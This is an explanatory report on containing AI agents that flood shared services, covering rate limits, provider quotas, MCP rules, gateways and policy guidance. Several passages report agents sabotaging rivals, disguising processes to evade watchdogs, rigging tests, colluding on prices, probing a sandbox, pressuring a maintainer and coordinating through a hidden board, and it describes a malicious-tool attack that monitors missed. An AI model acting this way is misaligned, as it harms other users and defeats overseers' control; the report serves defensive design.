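The rule requires controls that act before an order reaches the market. They must be reasonably designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that appear to be mistakes, including duplicates. To show why checking afterwards is too slow, the SEC gave the example of a program that sends 1,000 orders per second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker takes two minutes to notice a fault, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

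The controls must also be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't loosen them or switch them off. According to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*, a broker may use another company's software but must keep exclusive control and investigate the software itself. It may hand certain regulatory controls to a customer only if the customer is also a broker, is better placed to run them and isn't trading for its own account. The broker must review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify it.

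A company that lets agents use its API key is in a similar position to the broker. The provider sees only the company's name on each request, so the company is the last party that can tell the agents apart. Under an equivalent rule, it would have to check every request, before passing it on, against limits that neither the agent nor its owner could change. An owner's promise that the agent has a stopping condition would not be enough. The other agents should not have the power to cut an agent off, since some have used such powers to shut out rivals.

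Giving a broker exclusive charge of its controls doesn't make them independent, though. Knight was the broker, so the rule left the firm whose program failed in charge of the controls. The rule had applied to Knight for more than a year, but the firm's first review mostly listed the controls it already had and never considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The guardians on time-triggered buses meet a stricter standard, because they are separate devices that keep working when the sender fails.

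## Which assumptions of these designs fail when the sender is an AI agent?

Engineers who designed containment for cars and aircraft knew how many nodes a network had, how often each one needed to send and how long its longest message took. They also assumed that nodes seldom failed together and that a node couldn't alter its guardian. AI agents can break all five assumptions, though some of these failures are easier to fix than others.

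### One agent with many identities

An aircraft switch identifies a computer by its cable, and a computer can't grow a second cable. An AI agent, however, can start sub-agents or open new accounts. Suppose the search service in the twenty-agent example limits each agent to 5 requests per second, and the looping agent starts ten sub-agents that loop too. If each sub-agent gets its own limit, the offered load is

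19 × 3 + 11 × 5 = 112 requests per second.

The service has to drop about one request in nine. A healthy agent that needs three searches per task, and gives up at the first refusal, completes only 71% of its tasks. Eight sub-agents would have been enough to overload the service, and 39 would bring the load back to 257, its level without any limits.

Fair queueing tolerates a few more identities. The healthy agents get all their answers as long as the looping agent has no more than 14 identities, because an equal share is then at least 3 answers per second. But if the looping agent spread its 200 requests per second over 100 identities, each sender would get only 0.84 answers per second. The nineteen healthy agents would together get 16 answers per second, fewer than the 22 they would get if the service dropped requests at random.

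Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the UK AI Security Institute reported that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model used GitHub accounts that other agents had opened. The concern was a cyberattack, but if those copies had flooded a service that counted requests by account, the service would have attributed the flood to the wrong agent.

The most direct fix is to make sub-agents share their parent's budget. The service accepts a request only if both the sub-agent's bucket and the parent's have a token. The looping agent and its ten sub-agents can then send at most 5 requests per second in total, even if they start more sub-agents. Like fixed slots, a shared budget also restricts legitimate large teams, so their owners need a way to apply for a bigger budget.

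Inheritance works only if the service can tell which agents belong together. A limit on the owner's account would be enough at a single service, but it wouldn't identify the faulty sub-agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) points out that accounts separate only the activities of different users.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes two tools that would help. Identity binding verifies a person or company and links an agent to them. An agent ID uniquely identifies one running copy of an agent and can link a sub-agent to the agent that created it. Chan and colleagues compare agent IDs to the process IDs that operating systems use to monitor programs and restrict their resources.

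Existing credentials only partly identify the sender. An OAuth token, which lets a program act for a user at a particular service, can't link an agent's activity across services or connect sub-agents to their creator. Internet addresses can change, and several users may share one.

With identity binding, the search service could set one limit per person. Overloading it would then take nine verified people instead of one agent with eight sub-agents. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes such binding in a national identity layer for agents in China. The layer verifies each person once, and the person then links each agent in a separate step that includes registering the agent's public key. Sub-agents inherit the link if they share the parent's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

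Someone could still steal an ID or persuade other people to lend theirs. Binding also threatens privacy, since an individual or small business may not want to reveal its legal identity to every platform its agent uses. To apply a rate limit, a service only has to know whether two agents have the same owner. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the owner's name and release it only when necessary, such as for legal action. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) warns that if responsibility for an agent's actions can't be traced, people must either confirm each step or risk abuse.

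Adoption is a harder problem because ordinary programs don't have agent IDs. A service can require IDs if only agents use it, but if it also accepts requests from ordinary programs, an agent can write one and send its requests that way. Inheritance also misses work that an agent passes to somebody else's agent. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, an outsider used the owners' computing resources just by asking their agents to carry out tasks.

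### Requests that cost hundreds of times more

Engineers can calculate the longest time a CAN frame will occupy the bus because the frame has a maximum length, but a call to an AI agent has no comparable natural limit. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) showed how far the cost of a task can rise while the agent still completes it.

The team took ordinary tools and made a malicious version of each. The malicious tool eventually returned the correct result, but first its messages led the agent through a long series of wordy calls. The attacker controlled only the tool. The model, the agent's software and the user's request stayed the same. The team tested six models on 464 tasks from two standard collections:

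| Measurement | Ordinary tools | Malicious tools |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per task, largest increase (658 times) | 87 | 57,255 |
| Output tokens per task, smallest increase (66 times) | 1,298 | 85,037 |
| Success rate | 84–100% | 76–96% |
| Peak use of the memory that holds unfinished replies | Usually below 1% | 35–74% |
| Speed of a harmless workload on the same server | 2,871–5,093 tokens per second | 1,417–2,410 tokens per second |

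The success rate for malicious tools counts only tasks in which the agent both took the long detour and reached the correct answer.

The harmless workload lost between 35% and 66% of its speed, depending on the model and the tasks. Such harm to neighbouring workloads is rarely measured, but this result doesn't show how much of it one agent could cause, because the server was handling 25 tasks at a time.

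Filters that looked for unusual text didn't detect the attack. Safety models that read the whole record of a task, and the agents' checks on themselves, flagged it less than 3% of the time, since each call looked like a necessary step. Caps on tokens or tool calls limited how much the attack could consume, but it tended to use all that they allowed.

The team tested mostly models that are now old, using simulated tools and simple tasks that each needed only one tool. The factor of 658 is therefore a poor forecast for current agents, but it is still good evidence that operators can't judge a service's load by counting tasks.

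If an attacker could inflate a search by the same factor, a 10-millisecond search would take 6.58 seconds. The healthy agents in the example leave 430 milliseconds of spare capacity each second, so one such search every 15 seconds would use all of it. A limit of 5 requests per second would allow more than 75 searches in that time.

The fix is to limit each agent by the work its requests cause. The search service could replace the limit of 5 requests per second with 50 milliseconds of work per second, and the burst allowance of ten requests with 100 milliseconds of work. It can measure a request's work only after finishing it, so it would have to let an agent's balance of unused work time fall below zero. If an agent with a balance of 100 milliseconds made a 6.58-second search, its balance would fall to -6.48 seconds, and the service would refuse its requests for the next 130 seconds.

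Suppose an agent may have n requests in progress at once, and the service stops any request whose cost reaches C. The requests that it accepts from the agent in any t seconds then cause at most

b + rt + nC

of work, where b and r are the burst allowance and refill rate, now measured in work. The term nC is the price of not knowing costs in advance. With n = 5 and C = 6.58 seconds, an agent could cause about 33 seconds of work before its debt stopped it. Charging by cost therefore needs a concurrency limit and a cap on each request as well.

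Operators also have to choose the right unit for a budget. In experiments with the model Kimi K3, *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that output tokens were only 2.7% of the tokens processed but 51.1% of the cost, so an output token cost about 38 times as much as the average input token. Most of the input was text that the server had already processed and could reuse cheaply. A budget that counted all tokens equally would have been badly wrong. The right weights differ between models and tasks. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that input tokens accounted for most of the cost in eight other models, even with such reuse.

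Counting resource use against each agent protects the other agents, but it penalises an agent that a malicious tool has tricked into heavy use. The platform should therefore also record resource use by tool. If every agent that used a particular tool suddenly began using far more resources, operators could block the tool and leave the agents running.

### No normal rate to compare with

Broster and Burns's guardian for CAN requires a figure for how often each message is due, and an aircraft switch requires one for the gap between frames on each link. Nobody can supply such a figure for an agent that needs three searches to answer one question and three hundred to answer the next.

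Bai and colleagues measured how unpredictable agents' token use is by running eight models four times each on 500 real software problems. The problem that used the most tokens took about 7 million more on average than the one that used the fewest. When the same model repeated the same problem, its longest run typically used about twice as many tokens as its shortest, and some runs used up to 30 times as many as others.

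Experts' estimates of how long a task would take a developer were little help in predicting token use. Of the problems they expected to take less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. The models also predicted their own token use poorly. The correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39, so the forecasts accounted for at most about 15% of the variation, and all the models underestimated their use. A service that held each agent to its own forecast would have cut off many agents that were working normally.

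Repetition seems a more promising sign of a loop, and Bai and colleagues found that costly runs viewed and edited the same files more often. But for the models that used the most tokens, around half of all file actions were repeats, so a rule that treated repetition as a fault would constantly interrupt them. All the models tended to use more tokens on problems that none of them could solve, probably because they couldn't reliably recognise when to stop. An agent working on such a problem consumes resources for as little result as a babbling node, though it isn't malfunctioning in the same way.

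A monitor that tracks only spending can't distinguish planned spending from accidental. Carlini's 16 agents spent $20,000 as planned, while the accounting agent ran up $50,000 by accident.

Limits work better for a task that an agent has done many times. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* reports a typical geometric standard deviation of 1.34 for the cost of repeated runs of one task at one setting, so about two-thirds of runs cost between 1/1.34 and 1.34 times the typical amount. If costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about one run in 110 costs more than twice the typical amount, and about one in 11,000 costs more than three times the typical amount. A limit at three times the typical cost would then seldom stop a healthy run.

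This agrees with the ordinary variation that Bai and colleagues found, since four runs from such a curve would usually differ by a factor of about 1.8. It doesn't fit their most extreme cases, because a 30-fold difference would be practically impossible on that curve. The true rate of false alarms is therefore probably higher, so operators should require an agent that reaches the limit to ask for more, rather than make it lose its work.

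Rewording the task did not measurably change the spread. Cheaper tasks varied less in absolute terms, so operators can make budgets more predictable by splitting large jobs into small ones with a check between them.

Fair queueing avoids much of the problem because it needs no forecast, but someone still has to set the limit for a daily quota or a budget.

### Agents that fail together

The membership service in the Time-Triggered Architecture can handle only one new faulty node every two rounds. That limit is reasonable for hardware faults that occur at random, but AI agents often run on the same model with the same instructions, so whatever makes one fail may make the others fail too.

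In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents came online at the same time to build a game. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the code repository) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a swarm to build something impressive, over half the agents chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

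A repeated branch name does little harm, but the same tendency caused the flood in the job-queue experiment. Anthropic expects real-world agents to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be copies of Claude. It still expects them to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation.

Suppose each of the twenty agents loops on 1% of days. If their faults are independent, two or more loop on the same day about six times a year, and ten or more practically never do. If all the faults share a cause, such as a bad software update or a web page they all read, all twenty loop on the same 1% of days.

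Fixed slots, fair queueing, and rate limits that add up to no more than the capacity protect a healthy agent's share even if most other agents loop. Other designs can fail when only a few agents loop. If limits are overbooked at 10 requests per second per agent, six looping agents are enough to overload the service. With four cells, one looping agent in each cell harms everyone. With shuffle sharding, four looping agents that share no workers can flood all eight workers.

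Majority voting is also less reliable, because three copies of one model may well make the same mistake. For similar reasons, Anderson argues that a monitor should always be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different model family.

Agents can also copy each other's bad behaviour. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers revealed that their agents had coordinated through a hidden message board while attacking the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. One agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. Anderson cautions that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it's unclear how much the board changed their behaviour. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the test. Its staff once cleared the board without realising what it was, and the agents eventually made another.

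Operators can make agents less alike by using several models, but this adds work and doesn't help if the models all react the same way to a bad input. They can also introduce a new model or set of instructions to a few agents at a time, just as they would roll out a software update cell by cell.

Ordinary software should set random delays, because agents choosing "a random time" may all choose the same one. But delays only spread requests out, so they can't relieve a lasting shortage.

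### Senders that can reach the controls

An aircraft network switch accepts new traffic limits only on the ground, so a faulty computer can't raise its own limit in flight. AI agents often have administrator rights because they need them for their work, and those rights may also let them change the controls on their own traffic.

In its conflicting-goals experiment, Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different language. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and the program was on a fourth machine that they shared. Anthropic watched each run for four hours.

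The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Besides locking accounts and killing rival processes, they installed malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Anthropic counted a run as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all three agreed on a solution:

| Model | How the runs ended |
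|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Most ended by force or never settled |
| Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours; some agents apologised for sabotage and arranged a truce |
| Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours; in some runs an agent locked the others out, then reversed it and agreed to a truce |
| Mythos 5 | 98% ended in a truce, some of them after a similar lockout |

The newest model in the experiment was much better at making peace, but Anthropic warns that more capable models can also take forceful action more quickly. Even a lockout of only a few minutes denies the others service.

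A similar fight once started by accident when several Mythos 5 agents that were supposed to solve maths problems separately ended up sharing files and an API rate limit. Many killed the agents they were sharing with, and some disguised their own processes to avoid being killed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it occasionally takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and does so somewhat more often than Opus 4.8. In tests, the model also probed the limits of its sandbox, the restricted environment it ran in, when the task didn't require it.

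In the conflicting-goals experiment, the agents and the access controls were in the same fault-containment region. A rate limiter on a machine that agents administer has the same weakness, because an agent could turn it off or set every other agent's limit to zero. Operators should run the limiter on a separate machine, under credentials that no agent has. An agent that needs administrator rights can have them on its own virtual machine, but not on the machine that enforces the limits. A problem remains when the agent has to change the shared machine itself, as in Anthropic's experiment.

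Separating the guardian from the sender doesn't help if the guardian relies on what the sender reports about itself. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust program identify itself as a TypeScript one so that a rival's watchdog program would leave it alone. A guardian should count requests itself and identify senders by credentials it can verify.

An agent could also get around the guardian by pressuring an administrator to raise its quota. During cybersecurity testing, Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, according to Anderson. A large quota increase should therefore need a second person's approval.

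Any service that checks requests or identities is also a shared resource that agents can overload.

### Agents can read a refusal

AI agents also have abilities that bus nodes lack, which could make containment easier. A CAN node that loses arbitration tries again, whereas an agent that is refused can read the reason, use an earlier result, or ask another agent whether it already has the answer. If twenty agents each wanted 6 searches per second but a sixth of the searches were duplicates, sharing results would cut the load from 120 searches per second to 100. A guardian can't share results because it can only decide whose requests to refuse.

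Agents can also negotiate their own rules. Chan and colleagues describe research where agents negotiate in ordinary language and then switch to a more efficient data format. They also propose commitment devices, which enforce agreements between agents. Each of the twenty agents could agree to send at most 5 requests per second as long as the others did the same, and put down a deposit that it would lose by breaking the agreement. The truces between Mythos 5 agents suggest that recent models can reach agreements even after a fight.

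An agreement between agents may not serve their users. In several runs of one Anthropic experiment, Mythos 5 agents held a tournament to decide which language to use. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the losers abandoned their own users' instructions. In another Anthropic experiment, agents that were supposed to compete on price agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents sharing a service could also agree to keep a newcomer out.

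Negotiation can also make the group less effective. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) covers 77 scenarios in which agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba did everyday tasks that required them to share something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four test environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Some teams stalled as they grew, and some agents overrode other users' requests.

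The users were simulated, but the comparison is useful because a single agent handled the same conflicts better, which suggests that the difficulty came from coordinating several agents as well as from the scarcity. When agents shared a budget, a designated leader and clear priorities improved results. For food orders, the team blocked agents from ordering until they had read their messages, which fixed more failed orders than running the task again. That block is a simple guardian, since it stops an agent from acting at the wrong time whether or not the agent would have waited.

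Negotiation works best when healthy agents together want more than the service can handle. A looping agent may read many refusals without changing what it does, and a hostile one can agree to a limit and then ignore it. The service therefore still needs a limit it can enforce without the sender's cooperation, and the agents can negotiate how to divide the capacity that limit allows them.

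## What do agent platforms, protocols and standards provide today?

Operators of AI agents can already buy or switch on most kinds of limit, but few apply to each agent separately by default. The large model providers set limits for a whole organisation or project, so agents on the same account share one allowance unless someone divides it. The main protocol for connecting agents to tools requires rate limits but doesn't specify whose requests to count. To limit each caller separately, operators usually have to install a gateway.

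### Limits inside the agent

Agent frameworks such as LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK let developers cap the number of steps in a run. An agent that reaches the cap stops with an error, which is enough to end a simple loop.

However, the cap limits the agent's steps, not the requests they cause. In its first step, an agent could start a background script that keeps sending 30 requests per second after the run has ended. Sub-agents can also multiply the number of steps allowed. If the cap is 25 steps and each sub-agent has its own count, the agent in the delegation example and its 84 sub-agents could take 85 × 25 = 2,125 steps in total.

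Retry limits are another control on the agent's side. OpenAI's software libraries automatically retry requests refused because of a temporary rate limit or an overload. OpenAI advises developers to limit the number of attempts and the total time spent on them. Developers who write their own retry code should switch off the library's retries or count them too, because each attempt by their code can trigger several by the library.

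All these settings are in the same fault-containment region as the agent, so an agent that can run commands on its own machine may be able to edit the cap or start a second copy of itself without one. The settings are useful against accidents but offer little protection against a hostile agent.

### One allowance for the whole account

Model providers enforce their limits on their own servers, where a customer's agent can't switch them off. But none of the three largest providers sets a separate limit for each agent by default:

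- Anthropic's *Rate limits* apply to the organisation. Customers can set lower limits for workspaces, which are divisions of their account.
- OpenAI applies limits to the organisation and to each project within it, but not to individual users. According to OpenAI's *Project rate limits*, a customer can set a project's limit at or below the organisation's.
- Google applies limits to each project. Giving every agent its own API key makes no difference if the keys belong to the same project.

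Suppose the twenty agents use Claude Fable 5.2 through one organisation on Anthropic's Start tier, which allows 100,000 output tokens per minute. Each agent normally produces 3,000 tokens per minute, so together they produce 60,000. If one agent loops and tries to produce 200,000, total demand rises to 257,000. The limit protects Anthropic's other customers, but all twenty agents draw on one token bucket, so if Anthropic treats their requests alike, the nineteen healthy agents get only 39% of the tokens they need, as at the search service.

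Workspaces can fix this, but only if the operator configures them carefully. In Anthropic's example, an organisation with 40,000 input tokens per minute limits one workspace to 30,000, which keeps at least 10,000 for the others. Workspaces have no limit of their own by default, so unless the operator also limits the others, any one of them can use the whole 40,000 and leave none for the limited workspace.

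To guarantee every agent a share, the operator therefore has to limit every workspace and keep the total within the organisation's limit. If each of the twenty agents had its own workspace with a limit of 5,000 output tokens per minute, the looping agent would get 5,000 and the other nineteen would together get the 57,000 they need.

Anthropic also limits how quickly an organisation's use of a model can grow. This "ramp limit" is the organisation's highest recent usage per minute plus a fixed step, which varies by model. If the step were 10,000 tokens, the organisation in the example could produce only 70,000 tokens in the first minute of the flood. The healthy agents would get about 15,500 of these between them, instead of 22,000. The ramp limit protects the provider from a sudden surge, but it can make the first few minutes worse for other agents on the same account.

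OpenAI also refuses requests when traffic grows too fast. It advises customers who have reached a million input tokens per minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes.

OpenAI counts refused requests toward the limit, which could make a flood more harmful because an agent can use up the shared allowance with requests that never get an answer. Suppose the organisation may send 6,000 requests per minute and a looping agent sends 12,000. If OpenAI counted requests over a sliding minute, the count would never fall below the limit, and every agent would be locked out until the loop stopped. Aircraft network switches avoid this problem because they don't count discarded frames toward the sender's limit.

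OpenAI also counts a request's tokens as either its maximum permitted reply length or an estimate based on the request's length, whichever is larger. Ten requests that each permit a 15,000-token reply would use up a 150,000-token allowance, even if every reply were one line long. Anthropic counts output tokens as the model produces them, so setting a high maximum doesn't use up the output limit.

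### When the money runs out

Spending limits protect the owner's budget, but an organisation-wide limit can cut off every agent at once. Anthropic's Build tier caps spending at $1,000 a month. Suppose an organisation on that tier normally spends $25 a day, and on the first of the month one agent starts spending $50 an hour. The organisation reaches the cap in less than 20 hours, and all its agents lose access until the next month unless it gets a higher limit. If that agent had been in a workspace with its own limit of $100, only that workspace would have stopped, after about two hours.

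The default workspace is an exception, because a spending limit there might not count or stop some usage, including sessions of Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents. The organisation's limit still applies, so an operator who relied on the default workspace's limit might not notice the uncounted usage until it reached the organisation's limit and every agent stopped.

Google has a faster control for some customers, depending on their billing history. It limits a project's spending in any rolling ten-minute period to $10 on the lowest paid tier and $200 on the two higher ones. At $200, a project can spend at most $1,200 an hour. An agent spending as fast as the accounting agent that ran up $50,000 in under an hour would reach the $200 limit within 15 seconds, if Google's count kept up. The limit applies to the whole project, so it would also stop any other agents there.

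Alerts are weaker because they don't stop anything. OpenAI can notify a customer whose usage stays near a limit, but somebody has to read the message and act on it. At Knight Capital, nobody acted on the warning messages from the firm's own system.

### Who can change a provider's limits

Anthropic's *Rate Limits API* lets customers change workspace limits through software, but an agent can't use it with a key that works in only one workspace. The API accepts administrator keys, and also organisation-wide personal keys, which have their owner's permissions. An agent with an administrator's personal key could therefore raise its own workspace's limit or set every other workspace's limit to zero. It couldn't exceed the organisation's limit, which customers can't change through this API.

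Each OpenAI project has its own keys. OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform* lists full permissions as the default for user-owned keys, so operators should choose the restricted option for an agent. Changing a spending limit requires permission to manage the relevant settings, according to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*.

These controls are too slow to stop a misbehaving agent in an emergency. A change to an Anthropic workspace's limits takes effect within about an hour. In the search example, the healthy agents would lose about 125,000 answers in that time. OpenAI likewise warns that changes to spending limits can take time to apply. Operators therefore need to set these limits in advance and have another way to cut off an agent quickly.

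The providers' guides explain how the limits work but give no measurements of how well the limits protect agents on the same account from each other. Anthropic describes its limits as maximums, not guaranteed minimums. Google doesn't guarantee that the specified capacity will be available either, so an agent could stay within its share and still have to wait because the provider is overloaded.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

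In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting agents to tools, a tool runs on a server, and the program that calls it for the agent is the client. The protocol's rules distinguish between what implementers must do, what they should do and what they may do. The current version came out on July 28, 2026, and Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) contains its main rules for tool calls. Those that matter for flooding, together with two from an extension for long-running work, are:

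| Who | What | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Limit the rate of tool calls | Required |
| Client | Stop waiting for a tool after a set time | Recommended |
| Client | Keep a log of tool use | Recommended |
| Application | Let a person refuse tool calls | Recommended |
| Client | Wait for the suggested interval before checking on a long task again | Recommended |
| Server | Limit clients that check more often than that | Permitted |

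Model Context Protocol (2025) already included the first rule. The rule doesn't specify a number or say whether the limit should apply to each agent, each company or the whole server. A search service that limited all callers combined to 100 calls per second would comply, but the looping agent could still take 78 of those calls.

A product can therefore follow the rule without separating agents. Splunk's *MCP Server rate limiting* describes a global limit and a limit for each tool. Only an administrator with a particular permission can change these limits, so an ordinary agent cannot. But if all the agents share the same global or per-tool limit, one of them can use it up.

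The July version makes it easier for a gateway to count calls to each tool. Requests sent over the web must now name the tool in a header, a label outside the message body, according to the project's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A gateway can then apply a lower limit to a resource-intensive tool without reading the message body.

But the header doesn't identify the agent. Each request also contains the client program's name and version, but the client supplies these itself, and twenty copies of one program would normally give the same name. A limiter therefore needs a separate credential for each agent.

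The new version also removes sessions, which could weaken existing limits. Without sessions, an operator can run several copies of a server and send each request to whichever copy is next. Suppose the search service runs eight copies, and each counts requests separately and allows an agent 5 per second. The looping agent's 200 requests per second would arrive as 25 at each copy, and the service would accept 8 × 5 = 40 of them. The copies need a shared count, or a gateway that counts requests before distributing them.

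According to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*, the new version shifts critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators. They already had much of the responsibility for handling flooding, because the old rule didn't specify what the limit should protect.

*Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) addresses the kind of polling that overwhelmed the job queue in Anthropic's experiment. It specifies how a server can start a long-running task in the background and give the client an identifier for checking on it later. The server can also suggest how long to wait between checks, which is five seconds in the paper's example. At that interval, twenty agents each waiting for one task would send 4 requests per second in total, compared with 600 if each polled 30 times per second.

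An agent can ignore the suggestion, and the server is allowed but not required to enforce it. Servers that often run long tasks should enforce it, because the protocol's required limit covers tool calls but not requests to check on a task.

Background tasks also let an agent request a great deal of work with little effort. Akamai warns that attackers could abuse them to disrupt a service. If each task takes ten minutes and an agent may start five per second, the agent could have 3,000 tasks running at once without exceeding its rate limit. The server therefore also needs to cap each agent's unfinished tasks.

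### Gateways that count each caller

A gateway can count each agent's requests separately if each agent has its own credential, even when the provider behind the gateway sees only one customer.

Some gateways also cover Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents from different companies pass work to each other. MuleSoft's *A2A v1 Token Based Rate Limit Policy* gives each key a budget of tokens for a set period and counts both requests and replies against it. Once a caller has used up its budget, the gateway blocks its requests until the period ends. If the period is fixed, a caller can use up one budget just before it ends and another just after.

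API7's *Rate Limits and Budgets* describes a gateway that rejects a caller's A2A requests when a budget covering the caller's key runs out. Rejected requests never reach the receiving agent, so they use none of its capacity.

It's harder for a gateway to measure how much work an accepted A2A request causes. The protocol has no field for an agent to report its usage, so API7's gateway estimates the tokens in the text and records the cost as zero. A budget in dollars therefore probably wouldn't limit these calls. Counting the tokens in messages is only slightly better, because a 50-token request could set another agent to work for hours and the reply might be just as short. The agent that receives the work needs its own limit on how much it will do for each caller.

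An agent that has the provider's key can bypass the gateway and call the provider directly. The operator should keep that key in the gateway and give each agent its own key that works only at the gateway. The gateway can then cut off one agent by rejecting its key, without waiting for the provider to apply a new limit. No agent should have access to the gateway's settings.

Agyemang and colleagues ran the best test so far of a gateway for agents, and their proxy greatly reduced failures among simulated coding agents. Those agents competed on equal terms under one shared cap, so the result is good evidence for coordinating retries but doesn't show how well separate budgets would contain a single flooding agent.

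### What the guidance recommends and who has to follow it

The Australian government's August 2026 report on multi-agent systems, by Reid and colleagues, has some of the most specific advice. It divides deployments into three groups by who governs the agents, because this determines who can enforce a limit.

When one organisation runs all the agents, they recommend that the platform cap the number of sub-agents running at once, the rate of API calls and total resource consumption. Shutting down an agent should also shut down the sub-agents it started, and each agent should have a time limit so that an orphaned one stops by itself. The caps limit the harm if the shutdown signal fails to reach some sub-agents. Each running copy of an agent should have its own identity, and agents shouldn't share credentials.

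An agent can't alter these caps as long as the platform enforces them outside the agent's control. The shutdown signal is less reliable if it has to reach sub-agents through the agent being shut down, since a broken or hostile agent might never pass it on. A platform that keeps its own list of sub-agents can stop them directly.

Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint fails when several organisations share a service, because agents that hold back lose out to those that don't. They recommend that the platform use prices, quotas or rationing, and automatically slow or pause traffic when total use passes a threshold. The platform shouldn't tell agents the threshold, because they might adapt their behaviour to it.

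That advice is compatible with telling customers how much of their allowance is left, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. An agent that can see its own limit can slow down before it causes an error. But a hostile agent that could see the level of total use at which the whole system pauses could push usage just past that level to stop everyone else.

On the open internet, no common authority can set such rules. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that each organisation set hard limits on how often its own agents act, how often they call tools and how much they consume in total. The limits can apply to one agent or to a whole team. A team limit would prevent an agent from escaping its own limit by starting sub-agents. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the thresholds is difficult.

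None of this guidance is binding. Australia's industry department funded the report, but its disclaimer says that publication doesn't commit the government to any course of action. OWASP's entry on unbounded consumption recommends rate limits and quotas for each source of requests. Both that entry and OWASP's separate list of risks for agentic applications are voluntary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, but it isn't a regulator, and companies generally follow its standards by choice unless a law or contract requires them to.

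MCP's rule on rate limits is stronger in one respect, because a server that ignores it doesn't conform to the protocol. Customers can therefore require suppliers to follow the rule, although even a very weak limit would satisfy it.

Organisations that share a service can go further by writing limits into their agreement, as Reid and colleagues suggest, and the operator can enforce them on its own servers. The agreement should specify the unit each limit covers, since 100 requests per second for each agent is very different from 100 requests per second for each company.

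It could also require a test. Reid and colleagues recommend deliberately causing faults in a complete system of agents to find out whether the system contains the faults or makes them worse. For flooding, an operator could make one of twenty agents send 200 requests per second to a test copy of the service, and compare how many tasks the other nineteen complete before and during the flood. The operator could repeat the test with ten sub-agents, or with a few very resource-intensive requests, to check whether the limits are based on the right measure.
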